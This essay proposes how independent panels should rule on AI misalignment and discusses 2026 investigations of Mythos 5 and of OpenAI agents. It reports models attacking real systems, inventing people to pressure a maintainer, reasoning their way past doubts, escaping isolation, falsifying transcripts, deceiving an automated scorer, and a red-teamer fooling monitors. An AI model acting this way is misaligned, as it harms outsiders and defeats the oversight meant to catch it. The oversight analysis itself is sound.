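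The third method is to change a fact in the record and run the model again from that point. If the model stops attacking when the target is obviously real, its belief about the target probably mattered. This test doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But the replay needs simulated responses from the outside world, and the model may notice that they are simulated. The replay also starts midway, so the model may just continue misconduct already in the record.

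Finally, one of Anthropic's interpretability tools generates a paragraph describing what a model's internal activity seems to represent, though the paragraph sometimes includes made-up details. For some answers where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output described the model as building a justification for continuing. That could be a sign of bad faith, or it could just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

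Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A panel ruling on deception should probably give more weight to replays, because a deceptive model could falsify both its chain of thought and its answers. The panel should also prefer comparisons to single percentages. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the outputs, and a classifier that is too strict affects both sides of a comparison about equally.

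### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. What a developer should do depends on which it was. If a confused model deletes monitoring code, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough, but a model that intends to escape monitoring would look for a way round the filter.

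The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up search results after researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It had taken the material for a kind of attack it was trained to ignore. In another case, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once they were told that shutdown took priority. The cases show that a panel should look for innocent explanations, but not how common such explanations are, because the cases were chosen to make this point.

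The post's example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The investigators gave it a small programming task that included adding an automatic check for type errors, which arise when a program uses the wrong kind of data. The existing code was full of these errors, so the check blocked the model from saving its work. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

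The investigators tested explanations by deriving predictions from them. If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less as the number of errors fell, and it did. If it had wrongly concluded that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. To look for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose to show less more often after cheating, but this one didn't. They concluded that the model was really being lazy, and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

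This is a good procedure for a panel to copy, but the last step doesn't quite test the definition. An employee can know that her manager would object to a shortcut and still take it without hiding it. Kimi's advice as an outsider suggests it knew what it ought to do, which comes close to misalignment as the post defines it. The concealment test bears more directly on deception, and the "no" on that test seems fair as a provisional finding.

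### Anthropic revises its verdict

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and later found a fourth. They took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew this explanation. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that it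 should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real company's database. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

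This comparison is suggestive, but the original model, unlike the fresh copies, had read an instruction saying that it had no internet access. That gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Some of the gap may therefore reflect reasonable inference from a false premise.

The replays are harder to explain away. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief about the target was therefore not what permitted the attack, whatever it actually believed. When the record explicitly identified the target as a live system on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in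 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Another experiment suggested that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Its answers were also unstable. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

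Anthropic did not conclude that Mythos 5 had lied about the simulation. It found no evidence in the model's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and readings of its internal activity only weakly suggested that it had unstated doubts. This verdict falls between the two categories of model forensics, because a model that avoids noticing that it is causing harm has not made an innocent mistake, but nobody has shown that it knew about the harm.

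The same methods gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic studied closely. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it wasn't, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so the original outcome may have been lucky. But when the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, soon after its original target had disappeared.

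Claude Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but thought it had permission to attack. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed its behavior. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. All three models attacked real systems, but a panel that asked only whether each one had "believed it was in a simulation" would have missed that Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it thought it had permission.

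### One incident, two assessments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

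Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would start such conduct unprompted, because the runs weren't independent. According to UK AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

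In August, AISI already described the model's conduct towards the maintainer as goal-directed deception that emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI was unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. These statements are compatible because the first is about what the model tried to make the maintainer believe, and the second is about what the model itself believed.

In October, AISI investigated the second question by replaying the most serious run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Long runs contain more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The team added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet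 was real. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. These results look worse than Anthropic's September result, in which one clear statement stopped the original attack. Where the text was placed may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its additions in a summary of past work, and Anthropic had found that reminders lose their effect within a few turns.

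Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, this gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A panel that relies on such a gap should therefore see results for several wordings of the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which supported carrying on. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Others were circular, such as that the exercise had to be solvable and so the maintainer had to be part of it. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't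 explain them. The team concluded that Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning" to complete its task.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is less one-sided than it appears. Because the maintainer really was a person, a bad argument that he was real would have reached a true conclusion and been easier to overlook. A panel could ask for a matching case in which the maintainer is simulated, attacking him is allowed, and some of the model's available routes require treating him as real. The case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger if the model's errors still favoured whatever let it continue.

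Anthropic called the use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer in the same incident "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This moral judgment of how the model treated the maintainer is compatible with a diagnosis of motivated reasoning, which describes how the model reached its conclusions.

The two bodies differ more clearly about newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether the improvement since then came from better training or from evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably in a test). In AISI's set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for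 Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore would not attribute the drop to better alignment. Anthropic had suggested in September, with some experimental support, that changes to training had reduced biased reasoning. Both training and evaluation awareness may have contributed to the drop.

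A panel should not count agreement between the two assessments as two independent verdicts, because AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, and AISI used an Anthropic model to run the simulations and classify the results. METR, an outside evaluator, is to review both sets of incidents.

### A form for the verdict

A panel could avoid much of this confusion by ruling separately on four matters before anyone uses the word "deceptive". The right-hand column gives one possible ruling on Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's most serious run.

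| Part of the verdict | What the panel has to establish | Possible ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Its actions and statements, and whom they affected | Invented people to pressure a real maintainer into accepting malicious code |
| What it had evidence of | What a careful reader of the same record would have concluded at that moment | That the maintainer was probably a real outsider; whether the model accepted this cannot be decided |
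| What it aimed at | The outcome it sought, whom it tried to mislead, and which changes in the situation stopped it | To complete its task by misleading the maintainer; no sign of a further goal; intent to mislead AISI not shown |
| How far this generalises | Rates in other settings, and whether the model recognised the test | To other simulated cybersecurity exercises; unknown beyond them |

The second row has to refer to a particular moment because the record changes. By the time of the most serious actions, Mythos 5 was reading summaries it had written itself, which described real people as "personas". An earlier error had therefore become part of the evidence for later decisions. AISI replaced those words with neutral ones before its replays, and most of the other models then consistently said that the attack would harm a real person. Their answers are fair evidence of what a careful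 reader would conclude from the corrected summary, but weaker evidence of what one would conclude from the summary Mythos 5 actually had.

For the third row, the panel must say who the target of the deception was. The model's conduct towards the maintainer fits the definition of strategic deception well. The model wanted him to believe that other people supported the code, so that he would accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, much like the dog that changes its approach when its owner is sceptical. The panel would still have to decide whether persistence in a single run makes the attempt "systematic". If the model sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, that would partly excuse its conduct. But a bluff in poker is also deception, and the maintainer, unlike a poker player, had not agreed to take part.

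Whether Mythos 5 deceived the people running the test is a separate question, and the right answer for now is "cannot be decided". The experiment with private notes suggests a way to settle it. Investigators could run the test many times with several wordings, vary whether the model expects its operators to read its answer, and check whether its account of the target changes. They would also need to vary what the operators could do in response, since a model that becomes less candid only when someone could stop it is probably trying to avoid being stopped.

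## Choosing the panel and protecting it from capture

Few people could rule on every part of the verdict proposed for Mythos 5. A judge would have to follow an agent's log through a very long run, recognise a badly designed replay and decide whether the conduct fits a definition of deception. Most people who can do the first two work for an AI developer, used to work for one, or need a developer's permission to do their research. A panel without any of these people would struggle to understand the evidence, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a panel made up entirely of them.

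### Expertise and size

A panel ruling on deception should include at least one member who has trained or run similar agents, because a habit left over from training is easy to mistake for a plan. Another should design experiments professionally. A third might come from criminal law or research on animal behaviour, where people regularly infer intent from actions. An accident investigator would know how to treat records from a company with an interest in the outcome.

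A panel on an interpretability method also needs someone who would use the method at work and someone who builds competing methods. The method's inventors and its best-known critics should give evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

More members help less than one might expect. Suppose each judge, working alone, would get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But judges who trained in the same few groups tend to make the same mistakes. When judges estimate a number and average their answers, n judges whose errors correlate at ρ are worth

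n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. The sixth and seventh seats should therefore probably go to people from other fields. Five to nine members seems about right. On a smaller panel, one absence or one conflict that comes to light late could decide the result, and on a larger one it becomes hard to get everybody to read the file.

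### Who appoints and pays

In most private auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence on the effects of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hired themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. It covered 473 plants, and they randomly chose 233 to follow new rules. These plants no longer picked their own auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineering staff from technical colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

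Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the character of the auditor. But the new rules were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show precisely how much each part contributed.

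In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If each developer hires its own auditor, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, pay them from a levy on all large developers and send a second team to repeat part of each audit.

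Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because only a handful of organisations can currently do this work, so it might mean drawing one name out of three. Back-checks would also be harder. A second engineer can take physical measurements at the same chimney, but a second team reading the same transcripts may repeat the first team's mistakes. Back-checks would work best on the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the auditor saw all the relevant records and whether a sample of them shows the conduct described. For judgments about intent, the organisers could slip planted-truth cases, where they already know the answer, into the auditors' work and score the results.

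### Which conflicts should exclude someone

Medicine has had this problem for decades, because the doctors who know a drug best have often worked with its maker. *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members producing clinical practice guidelines in Canada and United States* (Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. Of the 288 panel members, 150 had a financial conflict, and 12 of those had not declared it. On government-sponsored panels, 16% of members had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others, which suggests that organisers can find experts without conflicts if they try.

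It is less certain whether conflicts change the advice. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found that guidelines whose authors had financial ties to a company were 1.26 times as likely to favour its product. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect. Adding advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews left the ratio at 1.26 and narrowed the interval to 1.09–1.44.

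The type of financial tie also seems to matter. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied how nearly 1,400 advisers to the US drug regulator voted between 1997 and 2011. Advisers without ties voted for a company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for those with ties only to that company and about 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

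An expert who advises only OpenAI is therefore probably a worse choice for a panel on OpenAI's models than one who works with every large developer. But ties to several companies offset each other only when the question sets one company against another. For example, *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes work with the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has no obvious reason to prefer one of the four, but it does have a reason to remain welcome at all of them. That could matter if a panel asked whether the whole industry monitors its agents well enough.

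Friendships and donors are harder to deal with than fees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard. Funding also links METR to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. At the time, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. An old grant is weak evidence of bias, but a panel should disclose such links before a critic finds them.

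The accountants' standard would be right for people who vote, but applying it to everyone involved might leave nobody able to understand the evidence. One solution is to have specialists with declared ties investigate, and a panel without such ties question them and rule. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (US Institute of Medicine, 2011) accepted a weaker rule for medicine, that members with conflicts should be a minority and the chair should have none.

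The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. I think these are too lenient for a panel's voting members, who also should not be recent employees of the company, people discussing a job there, close friends or relatives of the staff involved, or employees of competitors, who gain from a harsh verdict.

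### Signs of capture in a finished report

Readers rarely see a panel at work, so they have to look for signs of capture in what it publishes.

| Route | How it bends the finding | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The developer picks people who are likely to agree with it | No account of how members got their seats; well-known critics missing |
| Money | Members hope for fees, grants or more work | Vague statements about funding; a reviewer who returns every year and never finds a serious fault |
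| Access | The developer decides which records and models the panel sees | Conclusions from a sample the developer chose, with no estimate of what is missing |
| Scope | The developer rules out awkward questions in advance | Careful answers to narrow questions; nothing about causes or earlier cases |
| Redaction | The developer removes evidence or softens the wording | Conclusions without visible support; no description of what is gone |
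| Shared outlook | Judges and developer make the same assumptions | Charitable explanations that nobody tested; no dissent |

Readers can use these signs to decide where to press for more information, but the signs don't prove bad faith, because an honest team with too little time would leave several of them. The most detailed public case so far, an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, shows at least three.

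### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity exercise when many of them broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July METR published its view of what a full investigation of such an incident requires. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it, outside researchers should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

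The next day it agreed to a much smaller investigation. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI initially invited them to its offices for two days, then extended this to six through two further invitations. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

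The agreement allowed the team to ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It's a fair one, since many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route, although the answer also moves some of the blame from OpenAI's training to the exercise. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and what safeguards OpenAI had and how it planned to fix them.

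OpenAI also set the period the team could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators couldn't run replays with it, as Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and said that its own researchers had lost access too.

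The investigators got better records with each visit. On the first, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had chosen, then about 200 more. It also gave them a full copy of the agents' main message board, but only late on the last day. In its first draft, the team said that it could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three of the 15, and OpenAI found six when it searched harder. When OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, the results suggested that the team had only about 30% of the relevant activity.

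OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search that they could inspect. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. They estimated that the set covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the message board, with most of the gaps coming from interrupted runs.

The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It eventually found falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, and they were always small tests. If the team had published after the second visit, a panel asked about deception would have relied on records it wrongly believed were intact. Any panel can copy the sampling test, which needs no special access beyond a second source that mentions the same events.

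The final report gives an unflattering account of OpenAI's agents. Around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them, and the team found none that tried to alert a human. METR reports that the agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer they believed would check their work, but the team found only rare, weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

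A ruling on deception would depend heavily on that last finding, which is also the one most likely to be skewed by the team's choice of readers. The three investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, and a single transcript could run to millions of words, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read for them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The team found that Sol often favored the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out.

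OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. The team sent it six versions between 1 and 21 August, and in response to comments it changed structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. The 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

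### The objections and the replies

Critics called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why nobody outside OpenAI had examined the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which looked at least as serious. Several objected to using Sol to read the evidence, since this would fail completely if the models were covering for one another. Others said the work was not independent at all, because OpenAI controlled the text, the free computing and the next invitation. They argued that OpenAI could now take credit for outside scrutiny without having submitted to much. They wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US board that examines plane crashes, granted by law if necessary.

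The investigators had already conceded part of this in a footnote. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. They said the job would have been impossible in the time available without AI readers. They also pointed out that OpenAI had answered their questions openly and twice offered more data after they described what was missing.

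A month later, one of them gave a more general answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that nobody should have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions. She says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can form their own view and find out which evaluators are too friendly. She thinks the Hugging Face report came close to this, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is "about as good as mine".

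That is true of the sequence of events, which the report documents at length. It's much less true of the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people. That claim rests on Sol's reading of transcripts that outsiders can't see, and Cotra acknowledges that the team didn't publish the prompts Sol was given. A panel could have asked for another developer's open-weight model to read the same sample of transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and for a person to read every case where the two models disagreed.

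The footnote is the clearest published evidence about AI of pressure through access, and we have it only because the investigators volunteered it. I don't think it shows that they hid anything important, given how bad the findings were for OpenAI. The limits on scope did more damage. With this report, a panel could rule with some confidence on what the agents did, and more cautiously on what they were aiming at. But it would have to answer "cannot be decided" on how far the behaviour generalises, because the agreement excluded the relevant questions before the investigation began.

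### Better access and more redaction at Anthropic

The terms METR later agreed to for investigating the cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic answer several of these objections. According to Anthropic, the investigation was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

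METR has published the results of a different project at Anthropic, which studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

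Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and defended them as commercially necessary.

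The two projects suggest a trade-off between how much a reviewer sees and how much it can publish. METR saw a narrow slice of OpenAI's records and could publish much of it, whereas it saw much more at Anthropic but could publish less of what mattered. The subject may partly explain this, since competitors would want evidence about research speed. Evidence about why a model attacked someone should usually be less sensitive, unless the explanation involves how the model was trained.

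METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite having good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also reported to its donors that, earlier in the year, one of its researchers working inside Anthropic had played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. These examples don't answer Gyges's remaining objection, which is about power, because METR's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

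Developers' rights over METR's text have also varied widely within one year. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of four companies, METR let the companies approve the release of non-public evidence but gave them no editorial control. For its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

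| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers (May) | Internal models and non-public information | Approve which non-public evidence appeared |
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI (August) | Transcripts, messages and staff, over six days | Redact non-public information, except scope and terms |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Edit the summary, which METR then approved |
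| Review on misalignment, Anthropic (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Research speed, Anthropic (November) | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information |

A panel should refuse any clause that lets a developer veto publication, even though Anthropic didn't use its veto in October and redacted nothing. Readers can't tell how many reviews a developer has blocked, so the published ones may be more favorable than the full set.

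A panel can accept redactions for reasons agreed in advance, such as security and trade secrets, as long as it can always state its conclusions, its scope and the subject of each passage removed. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and publish a reply if it disagrees. Someone the developer did not choose should read the removed passages under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether those passages support the conclusion. In the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, that reader would mainly have needed to check whether the redacted evidence favoured a figure near 2 over one near 1.3.

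## Collecting and combining the experts' judgments

After the judges have read the file, somebody has to combine their opinions into one answer. If they talk until they agree, the answer may depend on who speaks first, who is most senior and who is most willing to sit through a long meeting. Researchers in risk analysis, medicine and ecology have developed more careful procedures, known as expert elicitation, for questions on which data are scarce. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide to modelling in public health, lists Delphi, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's method among the leading ones. IDEA is a newer procedure that developed from Delphi. These procedures differ mainly in how much the experts learn about one another's views and in whether the group or a formula produces the final number.

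### Four procedures

In Delphi, each expert sends an estimate to an organiser without meeting the others, and the organiser returns an anonymous summary of all the answers. The experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds, and the organiser combines the final estimates with a formula. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without embarrassment. But an expert who sees that she is far from the others may move towards them without having learned anything. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of obstetric fistula, goes further, describing Delphi as "forcing agreement". That is too harsh for a version that ends in a formula, but convergence in later rounds is still poor evidence that the group is right. An organiser can ask for reasons in every round and check whether the reasons changed along with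 the estimates.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", adds a discussion. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues describe the steps in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately records a first estimate. The experts then see all the estimates and discuss why they differ. They try to settle what the words mean, but they don't try to agree on the answer. Each expert then privately records a second estimate, and an analyst averages these, usually with equal weights. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

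IDEA usually asks for a quantity in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Hemming and colleagues report that this produces less overconfidence than asking directly for a range that should contain the truth, say, 90% of the time. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a practice question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, and having two outside specialists check the wording. It allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. It covers clinical trials for rare diseases, where experts don't have to read thousands of pages first, so an alignment panel would probably need longer.

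In the Sheffield framework, experts also start with private estimates, but a facilitator then leads them through the reasons for their differences until they agree on a single probability distribution. Because experts seldom come to believe exactly the same thing, the facilitator asks them what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would reasonably believe. The result is a single view with reasons, which is convenient for a developer who has to act on it. But it depends a good deal on the facilitator, and the final distribution doesn't show who disagreed.

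Cooke's classical model does not require the experts to discuss the questions with each other. They answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. A formula then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

The best evidence on judging research claims comes from SCORE, a large American programme on the credibility of social science. Some groups used a structured procedure called IDEA to predict whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study with new data. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that the project chose IDEA partly because it doesn't force members to agree. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports a success rate of 76% for the structured groups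 and 78% for prediction markets. About half of the 164 papers that SCORE tried to replicate held up, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Each success rate comes from the method's best-performing metric, which inflates it slightly. The results still suggest that experts who discuss the evidence and then answer separately can judge research they did not do.

IDEA is probably the best starting point for an alignment panel. It lets a judge who notices that a replay used a faulty summary tell the others, who can still decide that the fault is unimportant. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes a similar arrangement for journal referees, whose work resembles that of a panel ruling on an interpretability method. The Sheffield framework may suit the factual part of a verdict better, since readers need one account of what a model did.

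### Recording a judgment before discussion

IDEA and the Sheffield framework both collect private estimates first because people tend to stay close to the first figure or idea they meet, a bias called anchoring. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports what looks like a case of anchoring among three interpretability researchers who were checking AI-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, the software showed texts that activated it and phrases that three language models had agreed on when describing it. Two researchers studied the texts and formed their own idea of the pattern before reading the models' consensus, while the third read the consensus first.

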